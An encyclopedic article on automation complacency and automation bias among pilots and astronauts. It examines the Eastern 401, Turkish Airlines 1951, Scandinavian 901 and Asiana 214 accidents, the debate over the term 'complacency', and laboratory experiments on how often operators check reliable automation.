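# Automation complacency and over-trust in onboard computers in aviation and spaceflight

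## How crews are supposed to check an onboard computer

Automation complacency occurs when a person supervising an automated system checks it less than its possible failures warrant and misses a failure. The term comes from aviation, where computers took over much of the work of flying during the second half of the twentieth century and left pilots to monitor them. Astronauts are in much the same position. Automation bias, a closely related problem, occurs when people rely on a computer's output instead of seeking and weighing information themselves.

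Onboard computers control the flight path, calculate figures and detect faults. An autopilot holds a height or heading that the pilots have selected, and an autothrottle sets engine thrust, usually to hold a chosen speed. An autopilot in the wrong mode can fly the aircraft off its intended path. Computers also calculate figures such as the speed at which a loaded aircraft can safely leave a given runway, and a take-off speed based on a mistyped weight looks like any other. Fault detectors can miss a fault or raise a false alarm. Some systems also diagnose faults, naming the failed part and the action to take, and a wrong diagnosis can lead the crew to work on equipment that isn't broken.

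### Eastern 401

On the night of 29 December 1972, Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, a Lockheed L-1011 from New York, was approaching Miami when the green light that confirms a locked nose wheel failed to come on. The crew broke off the approach, climbed to 2,000 feet and headed west over the Everglades to work on the problem. The captain told the first officer, who was flying, to engage the autopilot. About six minutes later, the aircraft flew into the swamp. Of the 176 people aboard, 99 died in the crash and two more died later of their injuries. Investigators found no fault in the aircraft that contributed to the crash, except for two burned-out bulbs in the indicator light.

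The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reconstructed the descent from the flight recorder. According to its *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973), the autopilot probably stopped holding altitude some 288 seconds before impact, when one of the pilots pushed on the control column. The captain may have done this by accident as he turned to speak to the flight engineer. A push of 15 or 20 pounds, depending on which of the two autopilots was on, released the altitude hold without switching the autopilot off. The autopilot then held only the aircraft's pitch, the angle of its nose, which a pilot could change with light pressure on the control wheel. The Board believed that one or both pilots later reduced the throttles on purpose, probably while watching only the airspeed, and the aircraft descended because nothing was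 holding its altitude.

The FAA's *Lockheed Model L-1011*, a later summary by the US aviation regulator, attributes the crash to an "inadvertent autopilot disconnection". The NTSB found instead that the autopilot stayed on in another mode, so the crew got no disconnection warning. When the mode changed, a light on the panel below the windscreen went out and the letters "ALT" disappeared from two small displays.

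The altimeters also showed the descent throughout. A half-second chime sounded when the aircraft was 250 feet below its selected height, but nobody in the cockpit remarked on it. A controller in Miami saw a reading of 900 feet on his radar display and asked the crew how things were "comin' along out there", but did not mention the height. Seven seconds before impact, the first officer said they had done something to the altitude. The NTSB attributed the accident to the crew's failure to monitor the flight instruments in the last four minutes. Good practice and Eastern's training required one pilot to watch the progress of the flight at all times, but the captain had not made sure anyone was doing so.

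### Checking in an airliner

Airlines now build that rule into the division of work between the two pilots. At any moment, one is the pilot flying, who steers the aircraft or sets the autopilot that steers it. The other is the pilot monitoring, who watches the flight path, the systems and the other pilot. The captain can take either role. When something breaks, the pilot flying keeps flying while the pilot monitoring works through the problem. If they swap roles, they say so aloud.

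Each pilot has a mode annunciator, a display that shows which automatic mode is controlling the aircraft. On Flight 401, "ALT" disappeared from this display. Such a change is easy to miss because the only sign is a missing word, and the display can also be wrong. The two autopilots on that L-1011 had mismatched computers, and with one of them in use, a push of between 15 and 20 pounds would have cleared "ALT" from the captain's display but not the first officer's. The NTSB believed that the other autopilot was on that night, in which case both displays were correct and neither pilot noticed the change.

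A mode annunciator shows what the automation is set to do. To see what the aircraft is doing, pilots check raw data, which are direct instrument or sensor readings rather than a computer's interpretation of them. Examples include the altimeter, the airspeed indicator and a needle that points to a radio beacon. Pilots use spoken callouts to keep track of both. Many airlines have pilots read mode changes aloud, and the pilot monitoring calls out any drift from the planned speed or height and expects an answer, because a colleague who does not answer may be ill or absorbed in something else.

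The aircraft's computer shows faults on an alerting display, which on many aircraft types also lists the actions to take. Crews work from that list or from a separate checklist. Typically, one pilot reads an item and the other looks at the switch or gauge before replying. Before a step that is hard to undo, such as shutting down an engine, both pilots confirm that they have the right control.

How much these checks protect a crew depends on whether they are independent, meaning that they use information the computer's output did not depend on. An altimeter with its own sensor is an independent check on a computed height, but a second screen showing data from the sensor the computer used is not, however carefully both pilots read it.

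In a 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem with asking operators to monitor automatic systems. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) summarise her argument in *The ironies of 'human factors'*. Designers bring in an automatic system because it does the job more reliably or cheaply than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is working. They also leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, often without adequate support. An operator without the skill to do the job by hand will not know what to look for when watching a machine do it.

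### Checking in a spacecraft

Much of the routine checking on a spacecraft is automatic, because there is more equipment than the crew can watch and at times the whole crew is asleep. A caution-and-warning system compares sensor readings, such as cabin pressure, with preset limits and sets off lights and tones when a reading is outside them. Automatic fault detection can also shut down a suspect unit or start a spare before anyone has looked at the problem. Crewed spacecraft often carry backup computers too.

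Mission control acts as a second observer. The spacecraft radios its readings to the ground, where flight controllers each follow one system, such as electrical power or guidance, often with more data than the crew's displays show. Their check is not always independent, because if a sensor is faulty, the ground receives the same false value as the crew. Ground radar, however, measures the spacecraft's position without relying on the onboard computer. Controllers can help only while the radio link holds, and a fast sequence of automatic commands may finish before controllers can warn the crew.

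The Miami radar controller in 1972 was a kind of second observer, and his screen showed the correct height. But no procedure required him to warn crews about terrain, and he knew that his equipment sometimes showed a wrong height for a few radar sweeps. When the crew replied at once and sounded normal, he turned back to the five other flights he was handling.

### The terms

Complacency concerns how much a person checks. A pilot who hardly glances at the altimeter for an hour, because the autopilot has always held altitude, is complacent if the possible failures called for more frequent checks. Automation bias concerns what a person accepts as evidence, as when a pilot takes the computer's suggested route around a storm without looking at the weather radar.

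Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. For example, a crew might overlook a slow leak of cabin air when no alarm sounds, even though the pressure gauge clearly shows it. A commission error is following a wrong automated instruction or diagnosis, such as closing the valve the computer has named when the fault is in a different one.

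Trust is the belief that the machine will perform. A pilot expresses trust when she rates the autopilot as highly dependable on a questionnaire. Reliance is acting as though the machine will perform, for instance by looking down at a chart for a minute while the autopilot flies. Researchers can measure trust and reliance separately, and the two do not always go together. A pilot with too much to do may rely on a machine she does not much trust.

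### Where the word came from

After the Miami crash, before investigators had a settled word for the problem, the NTSB wrote of "overreliance" on automatic equipment. It expected this overreliance to grow as the equipment became more reliable. Pilots had testified that they depended on the autopilot more than its designers had anticipated.

In April 1976 NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) so that pilots, air traffic controllers and anyone else in aviation could report incidents in confidence. It received 1,464 reports in its first three months. In *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976) already identified automation, in the air and on the ground, as a source of problems whose seriousness "may not be fully understood". In one of their examples, radar data processing at an air traffic control centre in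 Miami failed for five minutes. The "display frozen" indication also failed, so the controllers saw an apparently normal picture that was out of date.

The word "complacency" does not appear in that first quarterly report, but the reporting system soon began using it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) quotes an ASRS definition of complacency as self-satisfaction that can lead to a loss of vigilance, based on an unjustified assumption that the system is in a satisfactory state. ASRS still uses the word, and a later bulletin repeats the view that complacency is harder to recognise than fatigue because everything seems to be going smoothly.

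### Complacency and bias as failures of attention

That definition describes a state of mind, but the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey shifted the emphasis to attention. They reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly treated as separate subjects, and argued that the two overlap.

In the studies they reviewed, complacency appeared when people had several things to do at once and manual tasks competed with the automated one for their attention, so a complacent operator need not be lazy or smug. Flight 401 is a good example. The first officer was handling a jammed light fitting, the captain was helping him and giving orders to the others, and the autopilot seemed to need no attention. Automation bias, they argued, depends on similar processes. Someone who accepts a computer's answer may never check the reading that contradicts it, or may look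 at the reading but take in too little of it. Their model also includes a feedback loop, in which each uneventful period with the machine strengthens the habit of paying less attention to it. The strength of this effect depends on the person, the situation and the machine, including how reliable the machine has been.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, and the bias affected teams as well as individuals. Airlines rely heavily on training, instructions and a second pilot, so it matters how far these laboratory results apply in the cockpit.

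### The objection that "complacency" is a label for blame

People have questioned the term "complacency" for almost as long as it has been used in aviation. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, cites a 1981 seminar paper in whose title the psychologist Earl Wiener asked whether the term was useful for air safety. It also quotes the researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who wrote in 2000 that to "claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator" for missing a signal, when the fault may lie in poor design.

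Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, called complacency a folk model, a popular explanation that swaps one label for another without breaking the behaviour down into anything measurable. They argued that nobody can prove such an explanation false and that people easily stretch it to situations it was never meant for. For example, a 1992 Flight Safety Foundation bulletin suggested that quiet cockpits and wider, more comfortable crew seats were more conducive to complacency. Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, called Parasuraman and Manzey's model circular. The worry is that an investigator infers a lapse of attention from the missed signal, and then explains the missed signal by the lapse.

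SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an online aviation-safety encyclopaedia, defines complacency as looking at something less often than one should. It argues that to show complacency, an investigator would have to know how often the person looked and how often they should have looked, and the right rate is very hard to define. A missed signal doesn't establish either rate, because people also miss signals that are faint or that don't meet their threshold for acting.

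This is a serious objection to the way accident reports use the word "complacency". It has less force against experiments, where researchers can record how often people look at an instrument and then ask whether that was too little. An experiment could also refute the attention account, which predicts more complacency when people have competing tasks.

The missed chime on Flight 401 proves little by itself, because it lasted half a second in a busy cockpit. The final descent lasted more than two minutes, and the crew's failure to act on a falling altimeter reading during that time is much better evidence that they were checking too little. But the NTSB found that the crew did not know how light a push would change the aircraft's pitch in the mode the autopilot had entered. Eastern's procedures did not permit pilots to fly in that mode, and the Board thought this might have kept them from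 understanding it. Hollnagel and Dekker describe a more extreme case, the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software pushed the nose down in two fatal crashes. Boeing had not made pilots or airlines aware that the software existed before the first crash.

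## Airspeed left to the autothrottle: New York 1984, Amsterdam 2009, San Francisco 2013

The crew of Flight 401 relied on an autopilot that had stopped holding their height. In three later accidents, crews relied on an autothrottle to control their airspeed and did not correct it in time, although their instruments showed that it was wrong. An airliner coming in to land has to stay within a fairly narrow range of speeds. If it flies too slowly, it stalls: air no longer follows the shape of the wings, and they lose much of their lift. If it flies too fast, it floats along the runway and may run out of room to stop.

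In New York in 1984, the crew relied on an autothrottle with a recent history of malfunctions. In Amsterdam in 2009, a false height reading caused a working autothrottle to cut thrust. In San Francisco in 2013, nothing was broken, but the pilot flying had unknowingly put the autothrottle into a mode that did not control speed.

### Turkish Airlines 1951

On the morning of 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul was approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in mist and low cloud. The first officer, who was flying, had about 4,000 hours in the Turkish air force, but this was only his seventeenth training flight on the airline's routes. The captain was his instructor and the pilot monitoring, and a safety pilot sat behind them to point out anything they missed. The aircraft stalled and fell into a field about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway. Nine of the 135 people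 aboard died, including all three pilots.

A 737-800 has two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground by timing a radio echo. The left one supplies the captain's display and the right one the first officer's. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport* (2010) explains that the autothrottle took its height reading from the left altimeter, whichever pilot was flying. The autothrottle switched to the right one only if the left altimeter's computer marked its reading as unusable.

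On this flight the left altimeter gave a height of -8 feet while the aircraft was at 2,000 feet. The altimeter reads between -2 and -6 feet when a 737 is on the ground, so -8 could not be a real height. But -8 was within the system's design range, so the computer labelled it normal. No fault flag appeared, and the autothrottle never switched to the right-hand altimeter, which was working correctly. Investigators did not find out why the left one failed.

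Just before touchdown in an automatic landing, the autothrottle closes the thrust levers in a mode called "retard flare". The mode engages when four conditions are all met: the radio height is below 27 feet, the flaps are out by more than 12.5 degrees, the autothrottle is in a speed-holding mode, and the aircraft is not holding or moving to a selected altitude. With a false height of -8 feet and the flaps already out, only the last condition was unmet while the aircraft flew level at 2,000 feet. When the crew selected a descent, that condition was met too, and the mode engaged.

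The crew needed a steep descent because the controller had turned them towards the runway late. They met its centreline 5.5 nautical miles out and about 170 feet above the glide path, the radio-guided slope down to the runway. They wanted idle thrust so that they could lose height and speed together, and the autothrottle set it, but for the wrong reason. The right autopilot, using the correct altimeter, followed the glide path and kept raising the nose to maintain lift as the aircraft slowed.

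The Dutch Safety Board reconstructed the approach from the aircraft's recorders:

| Local time | Height | Airspeed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:24:09 | 2,000 ft | 175 knots | Aircraft reaches the runway centreline |
| By 10:24:23 | 2,000 ft | 168 knots | Crew select the descent; "RETARD" appears; thrust goes to idle |
| 10:24:46 | about 1,300 ft | 169 knots | Aircraft reaches the glide path |
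| 10:25:10 | about 900 ft | 158 knots | Crew select landing flaps, then a speed of 144 knots |
| 10:25:23 | about 750 ft | 144 knots | Speed starts to fall below the selected value |
| About 10:25:38 | – | 126 knots | Box around the airspeed figure turns amber and flashes |
| 10:25:47 | about 460 ft | 107 knots | Control columns shake to warn of a stall |
| 10:25:56 | about 350 ft | – | Thrust levers reach full power; aircraft has already stalled |

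Nothing on the cockpit voice recording suggests that anyone noticed the low speed before the control columns shook to warn of a stall. The safety pilot then called out the speed. Within a second, the first officer pushed the thrust levers about halfway forward, but the captain took over the controls and the first officer apparently let go. The autothrottle was still on and moved the levers back to idle. One of the pilots switched it off, but the levers stayed at idle for several more seconds. In simulator tests, crews could recover if they applied full thrust as soon as the warning began. Boeing's test flights indicated that recovering after the wings had stalled would take 500 to 800 feet of height, and the aircraft had 450 at most.

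### What the Amsterdam crew could see

The first sign was on the mode annunciator, which read "RETARD" when the crew selected the descent. It should have read "MCP SPD", the label for holding the speed set on the control panel. Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, a study for the Dutch Safety Board, pointed out that the 737 uses "RETARD" for two autothrottle modes. In the mode used for an ordinary descent, pilots can soon move the levers by hand again and the autothrottle goes back to protecting the speed. Neither happens in the landing mode. A pilot who read the word could therefore still have taken it for the ordinary descent mode.

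Dekker thought a first officer on his seventeenth flight was unlikely to remember that the annunciator should have shown "MCP SPD". That explanation hardly applies to the captain, who had close to 11,000 hours on the 737. Turkish Airlines also told crews in its manual to call out mode changes, but the voice recorder picked up no such calls. Investigators who interviewed the airline's pilots found that some called the changes aloud, while others, citing Boeing's manual, only looked at them. Eye-tracking research had already found that pilots often don't look at the annunciator when a mode changes.

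For over a minute, reading the airspeed would not have helped the crew much either, because they wanted the aircraft to slow down and it did. The warning sign came after that, when the autothrottle should have added power but the levers stayed at idle and the speed kept falling. Dekker called this lack of change a "non-event", and he and the Board both cited research showing that people are poor at noticing non-events.

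The last 24 seconds before the stall warning are harder to explain. The airspeed was below the selected value, the nose was unusually high, and the box around the speed figure flashed amber for nine seconds. None of these indications depended on the faulty altimeter, so a glance at any of them would have provided an independent check. The Board criticised the vertical airspeed scale on modern displays because pilots have to read a number, whereas the needle's position on an older round dial showed a deviation. Still, the captain called out "500 feet" during this time. The height was on the right of his display, and an airspeed of about 125 knots, 19 below the selected speed, was at the same eye level on the left.

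All three pilots were busy with the landing checklist, which was late because of the steep descent. The captain read the items, the first officer answered, and the safety pilot warned the cabin crew to sit down. The altimeter fault had also delayed them. When they armed the speed brakes, panels that rise from the wings after touchdown, a green light showed that the brakes were ready, but an amber light meant they should not use the automatic setting. The amber light came on because the two altimeters disagreed. The crew spent nine seconds moving the lever in and out before accepting the green light.

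The crew had earlier clues too. A landing-gear warning sounded several times during the descent, although the aircraft was not close to landing, and the captain said "radio altimeter". Later the left autopilot would not engage. On the final approach the safety pilot mentioned a radio altimeter failure, and the captain agreed. The crew had therefore identified the faulty part but had not connected it to their airspeed.

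### Design fault and crew fault at Amsterdam

Pilots could not have made that connection from Boeing's manuals and training, which described the right-hand autopilot as working from the right-hand altimeter but did not mention that the autothrottle still used the left. The Dutch Safety Board called this arrangement a relic of the original 737, whose designers had given priority to the captain's side. It concluded that the crew could not have been expected to work out what the altimeter fault meant.

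The Board's evidence casts doubt on Dekker's other suggestion, that the crew may have set up the cockpit to keep the faulty altimeter away from the automation. Turkish Airlines crews normally used the right autopilot when the first officer was flying, and this crew had used it since leaving Istanbul. During the approach they also tried to engage the left autopilot, which would have made little sense if they were trying to isolate the left altimeter. More likely, they did not think the fault mattered. Dekker's larger argument, that nothing they had learned would have corrected them, does not depend on what they intended.

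Boeing knew that negative radio altimeter readings could trigger the autothrottle's landing mode. In 2004 its Safety Review Board considered two flights on which this had happened, at 2,100 feet and at 1,200 feet. After statistical analysis and simulator tests, Boeing decided this was not a safety problem. According to the Dutch Safety Board, Boeing thought that the fault was very unlikely below 500 feet and that pilots had enough warnings to step in. That same year Boeing told operators not to use the associated autothrottle for an approach if a radio altimeter was out of order before departure, but it issued no equivalent instruction for an altimeter that failed in flight.

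After the accident, Boeing argued that a checklist would not have been suitable, because a checklist has to start from a failure the crew can readily identify and this one set off no alert. The Dutch Safety Board accepted that a checklist might not be suitable, but said Boeing should have sent pilots a bulletin. Boeing's reply also shows the weakness in its 2004 decision, which relied on pilots to catch a fault that Boeing had not told them about and that their displays did not flag.

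Pilots often caught the problem. On each of the two days before the accident, the same aircraft went into the same mode in flight, and both crews disconnected the autothrottle and continued safely. The Board learned of four more cases, in which the crews also landed safely. These cases are good evidence that an attentive crew can recover, though the four additional cases all involved stabilised approaches, on which an unexpected loss of thrust is easier to see.

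Few of the earlier faults were reported to anyone who could fix them. Neither crew on the two preceding days wrote up the fault, because it had not recurred on the return flight or engineers could not reproduce it on the ground. Flight data from the accident aircraft contained 148 episodes of false radio height in ten months, while maintenance records for a slightly longer period listed 16 faults. Boeing received two reports of the landing mode activating in 2008, but estimated that altimeters across the fleet had given an unflagged false height 456 times that year.

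The strongest criticism of the crew is that they continued below 1,000 feet. Turkish Airlines required pilots in cloud to abandon an approach that was not "stabilised" by that height, with landing flaps set, checklists finished, and speed and thrust within limits. This approach failed on all of those points. Following the rule would have protected the crew even though they misunderstood the fault, because they could break off the approach without diagnosing it. Pressing the go-around switch would also have taken the autothrottle out of its landing mode. Dekker found no persuasive evidence that the approach was rushed, and saw the crew's choice as part of a common pattern in which early signs are reassuring and later warnings are weak. The decision was still a mistake, though the Board cited research by the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety body, showing that many crews land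 from approaches that do not meet the criteria.

The Dutch Safety Board held that the altimeter fault led the autothrottle to cut thrust too soon, and that the speed then fell to a stall because the crew did not monitor it and did not carry out the recovery correctly. Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from the Board's report. NL Times' *U.S. pressured Dutch Safety Board to downplay tech faults* (2020) described it as mainly blaming the pilots. In *Case study Turkish Airlines 1951*, written from a pilot's point of view, Albright (2016) complained that it blamed Boeing and treated the crew almost as bystanders.

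The Board did not publish Dekker's study until January 2020. *A Decade Later, Dutch Officials Publish a Study Critical of Boeing*, in The New York Times, reported that the release came a day after a newspaper investigation, and that the official report had left out or played down the study's main findings. American officials and Boeing had commented on the draft. Joe Sedor, who led the American team, defended such comments as normal practice. According to the NZ Herald, he accepted that reliance on a single sensor had contributed to both the Amsterdam accident and the later 737 MAX crashes, but warned against reducing the accidents to that one factor.

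The charge of suppression is only partly fair. The 2010 report says that pilots lacked the information they needed, that the automation surprised them, and that an absence of change is hard to notice, but it is much less direct about Dekker's conclusion on remedies. He wrote that Turkish Airlines' training and procedures at least matched the industry's standard, so a similar crew elsewhere could be caught in the same way. Telling pilots to "stare harder" at the machine, as he put it, would still let one faulty sensor remove their speed protection. An appeal to vigilance is tempting because the crews in the two preceding incidents caught the problem, but vigilance is not enough, since the crew of the third affected flight in three days did not catch it in time.

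### Scandinavian Airlines 901

On 28 February 1984, a Scandinavian Airlines DC-10 from Stockholm and Oslo was landing at New York's Kennedy airport in drizzle and fog, with cloud down to about 200 feet. The autothrottle was controlling the speed. The NTSB (1984) reported in a letter to the FAA that the aircraft had a 30-knot tailwind early in the approach, which faded to nothing at ground level. An aircraft gains airspeed as a tailwind dies away, so the autothrottle needed to reduce thrust. The airspeed stayed steady down to 800 feet and then began to rise.

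The DC-10 crossed the start of the runway at about the right height but some 50 knots too fast. It touched down about 4,700 feet down the wet, 8,400-foot runway. The captain steered right to avoid the lights at the far end, and the aircraft stopped in a tidal waterway. All 177 people aboard survived.

The airspeed indicators were an obvious independent check, and the crew had procedures for monitoring them and correcting the speed. The NTSB's *Runway excursion, Scandinavian Airlines System Flight 901* (1984) found that the crew disregarded those procedures, chose to land when they should have gone around, and relied too heavily on an autothrottle that had recently malfunctioned. The Amsterdam crew had to deal with a hidden link between two systems, but the New York crew could see the error without knowing how the autothrottle was wired, because the error was in the airspeed it was supposed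 to control.

This accident does not fit the usual account of complacency, in which a long run of good performance teaches people to stop checking, because the autothrottle's record gave the crew a reason to check more. The crew, occupied with a landing in fog, may instead have relied on the autothrottle without trusting it much. The accident alone establishes only that the pilots did not act on the airspeed, not what they believed about the autothrottle.

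The NTSB formally attributed the accident to three failings by the crew, and mentioned the faulty equipment only as something they should not have relied on. Its recommendations were broader. It asked the FAA to apply research on how automation affects pilots' performance to training and procedures. It also asked the FAA to have airlines review their speed callouts so that pilots would state how many knots too fast or slow they were, which is harder to ignore than a general remark about speed.

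### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 from Seoul struck a seawall just short of the runway in San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014). The weather was clear and the aircraft had no relevant fault. An experienced captain who was learning to fly the 777 was at the controls, and an instructor sat beside him as pilot monitoring.

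As at Amsterdam, the crew began the final descent too high. They had accepted an instruction from air traffic control to keep to 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway. According to the NTSB abstract in SKYbrary's *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013*, they then mismanaged the descent. To get down faster, the pilot flying selected "flight level change", a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the control panel. The crew had already set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that, so it began to climb.

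The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In flight level change mode, that action puts the autothrottle into "HOLD", which leaves the levers where the pilot put them. The mode annunciator showed the change, but none of the pilots noticed it. The pilot flying expected the autothrottle to protect him. The 777 has a function that can activate an inactive autothrottle when the speed gets too low, but it does not work in HOLD.

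At 500 feet, the airspeed had just come down to the target of 137 knots and the aircraft was close to the correct slope. The Flight Safety Foundation called these indications deceptive, because the speed was still falling quickly and the aircraft was about to sink below the slope. Thrust was at idle and the descent was too fast, so the approach was not stabilised. The crew could have checked the airspeed, the position of the thrust levers or the lights beside the runway that show whether an aircraft is too low. By the time they tried to go around, the 777 was below 100 feet, its speed had dropped to about 103 knots, and it could no longer climb away.

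The NTSB attributed the accident to the crew's handling of the descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and a late go-around. The contributing factors it listed included complexities in the autothrottle and autopilot that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had not described adequately. It also listed fatigue, the crew's nonstandard communication and the instructor's inadequate supervision. *Asiana 214*, in the trade publication AIN, reported from the Board's meeting that some of Asiana's instructors did not fully understand the autothrottle.

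Asiana's pilots had a better chance of knowing what their autothrottle was doing than the Turkish Airlines crew at Amsterdam, who had no manual explaining which altimeter theirs used. Boeing had documented the 777's HOLD mode, though poorly, and the annunciator displayed it correctly. Even a pilot who did not understand the mode could have saved the aircraft by watching the airspeed, so the NTSB's criticism of the design does not excuse the crew's poor monitoring.

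### Sensor comparison, low-speed alerts and training

The most direct remedy for the Amsterdam failure was to stop a single altimeter from triggering the landing mode. New 737s had come with autothrottle software that did this since 2006. It compared the two radio altimeters and blocked the mode if their readings differed by more than 20 feet. The software did not have to identify which altimeter was right, because a disagreement was reason enough not to cut thrust. But the FAA did not require the software, and about 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed, could not use it because they had another manufacturer's autothrottle. After the accident, Boeing developed a version for those aircraft, and the FAA ordered airlines to install it.

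The Dutch Safety Board found that, in tests of the existing software, the version that compared altimeter readings could not always prevent the unwanted mode. Some versions also acted on altimeter readings that were labelled unusable. Comparing altimeters would not have helped in San Francisco, where every sensor was working.

A low-speed alert covers more cases, because it responds to the loss of speed whatever the cause. The Dutch Safety Board asked Boeing and the American and European regulators to assess an audible alert and to require it if it proved effective. The 737 already had the flashing amber box, which appeared nine seconds before the stall warning on the Turkish Airlines flight, but the crew had to be looking at it to notice. A sound at the same moment would probably have helped, because the crew took nine seconds after the stall warning to reach full thrust. Boeing has since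 offered a spoken "airspeed low" alert on the 737.

The 777 in San Francisco had an audible low-speed alert, but it sounded too late, about eleven seconds before impact, when the aircraft was little more than 100 feet up with its engines at idle. Jet engines take several seconds to build thrust from idle, so a speed that is safe at altitude can be too low near the ground. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to develop requirements for alerts that account for an aircraft's height and thrust as well as its speed. A 2006 US certification rule already required new designs to guard against unsafe speeds while automatic flight guidance was in use, but the 737-800 and the 777 were older designs and did not have to meet it.

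Training changed as well, though not only because of these accidents. The Amsterdam captain had last been required to practise recovering from an approaching stall about thirteen years earlier, when he qualified on the 737. The Dutch Safety Board called for regular practice. US airlines have had to train pilots in stall recovery since 2019, under broader rules that resulted largely from a different crash in 2009. Turkish Airlines took steps to make its pilots' mode callouts consistent. In some of its 27 recommendations after San Francisco, the NTSB asked Boeing and Asiana to explain more clearly when the autothrottle does not protect speed.

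Crews still lose track of speed with an autothrottle in use. In September 2018, an American Airlines Boeing 757 was descending towards New York when its captain selected flight level change, the same mode that preceded the loss of speed control in San Francisco. Key.Aero's *Failure to monitor speed prompts aggressive 757 manoeuvres* reported the NTSB's findings that the crew did not monitor the speed adequately and then made abrupt control inputs. Three cabin crew were injured.

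## Experiments on watching a reliable machine

Experimenters can vary a machine's reliability to see whether people watch it more closely when it is less dependable. They count the failures people catch and use eye-tracking cameras to record where they look. Accident investigators cannot make this comparison because they cannot repeat an approach with the same crew and a less dependable autothrottle.

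### The automated gauges

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which a total of 40 people worked through a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. Each experiment had four half-hour sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described one experiment with 24 people, apparently the larger of the two, in more detail.

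Each participant had three jobs, in separate windows on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of its window, and switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level. They also watched four temperature and pressure gauges with the help of a computer. The pointers normally wavered around the middle of their scales, but 16 times in every ten minutes one of them shifted away from the middle. Usually the computer detected the fault, lit a red warning and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, but the fault was still visible on the gauge. The participant then had ten seconds to notice it and press the right key before it cleared by itself.

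All the participants first practised the three jobs by hand and caught most of the gauge faults. The experimenters then told them to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, because the gauges were now automated. They also said that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed.

For some participants, the computer caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block. For others it caught 9 in every block, and for the rest it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. In the first ten minutes, the participants with constant reliability and those with varying reliability did not differ significantly, but in every later block the varying group caught more of the faults that the computer had missed. The varying group's detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. For the last 20 minutes,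 the experimenters switched off the computer's fault detection. The constant group then improved but still did not catch up with the varying group.

The 1993 paper also reports a comparison in which people had only the gauges to watch. They then caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability varied. Evidently they could see a shifted pointer but missed it when other work competed for their attention, as Parasuraman and Manzey's later attention account would predict.

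A computer that misses seven faults in ten minutes is unlikely to inspire much confidence, but people who worked with one caught about the same share of its misses as people whose computer missed two. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people stop checking a machine because it is nearly perfect, although with 24 people divided among four conditions, it could have failed to detect a modest difference. The clear effect was that people caught a larger share of the misses when the computer's reliability changed over time. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's work on mindlessness. In her account, people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and each similar encounter strengthens that view. A computer whose performance keeps changing gives them less chance to settle on one.

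Even the better computer in this experiment was far less reliable than an autopilot, which may work for years without its pilots seeing a fault. Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to that reliability in 1996 by testing automation that failed only once. Participants were more likely to miss the failure when it came late in the session than early.

That result may have occurred because people had learned to depend on a machine that had so far always been right, or because they had tired of watching. Mumaw and Billman note in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that 15 minutes of sustained watching can be enough to make performance worse. An experiment with a single failure at the end of a session cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the consequence for an airline is much the same, because the crew are least attentive when the rare failure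 occurs.

### How often an ideal observer would look

The researchers Moray and Inagaki argued that a missed failure proves complacency only if the person looked less often than an ideal observer would have. Even an ideal observer misses some failures, because nobody can watch everything at once.

A small example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that each look at a gauge costs a pilot 1 point, for the attention it takes from other work, and that a failure costs 15 points for every minute it goes unnoticed. The pilot looks every *T* minutes, and a look always reveals a failure. Failures start at random moments, so on average each one lasts for half an interval before the pilot finds it. With *f* failures an hour, the hourly cost is:

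60/*T* + 15 × *f* × *T*/2

The first part is the number of points the pilot loses by looking, and the second is the number lost to failures the pilot has not yet found. If there are two failures an hour, the best interval between looks is two minutes, at which each part comes to 30 points and the total to 60. Looking every minute or every four minutes raises the total to 75.

If the machine becomes a hundred times more reliable and fails once in 50 hours, the best interval between looks lengthens to 20 minutes and the total falls to 6 points an hour. The best interval grows with the square root of the time between failures, so failures a hundred times rarer call for a tenth as many looks. For a pilot who kept looking every two minutes, the total would be just over 30, nearly all of it from looks that found nothing. The ideal observer now takes ten minutes, on average, to find a failure, up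 from one. An investigator who knew only about one failure and the ten-minute delay in finding it might well wrongly call an ideal observer complacent.

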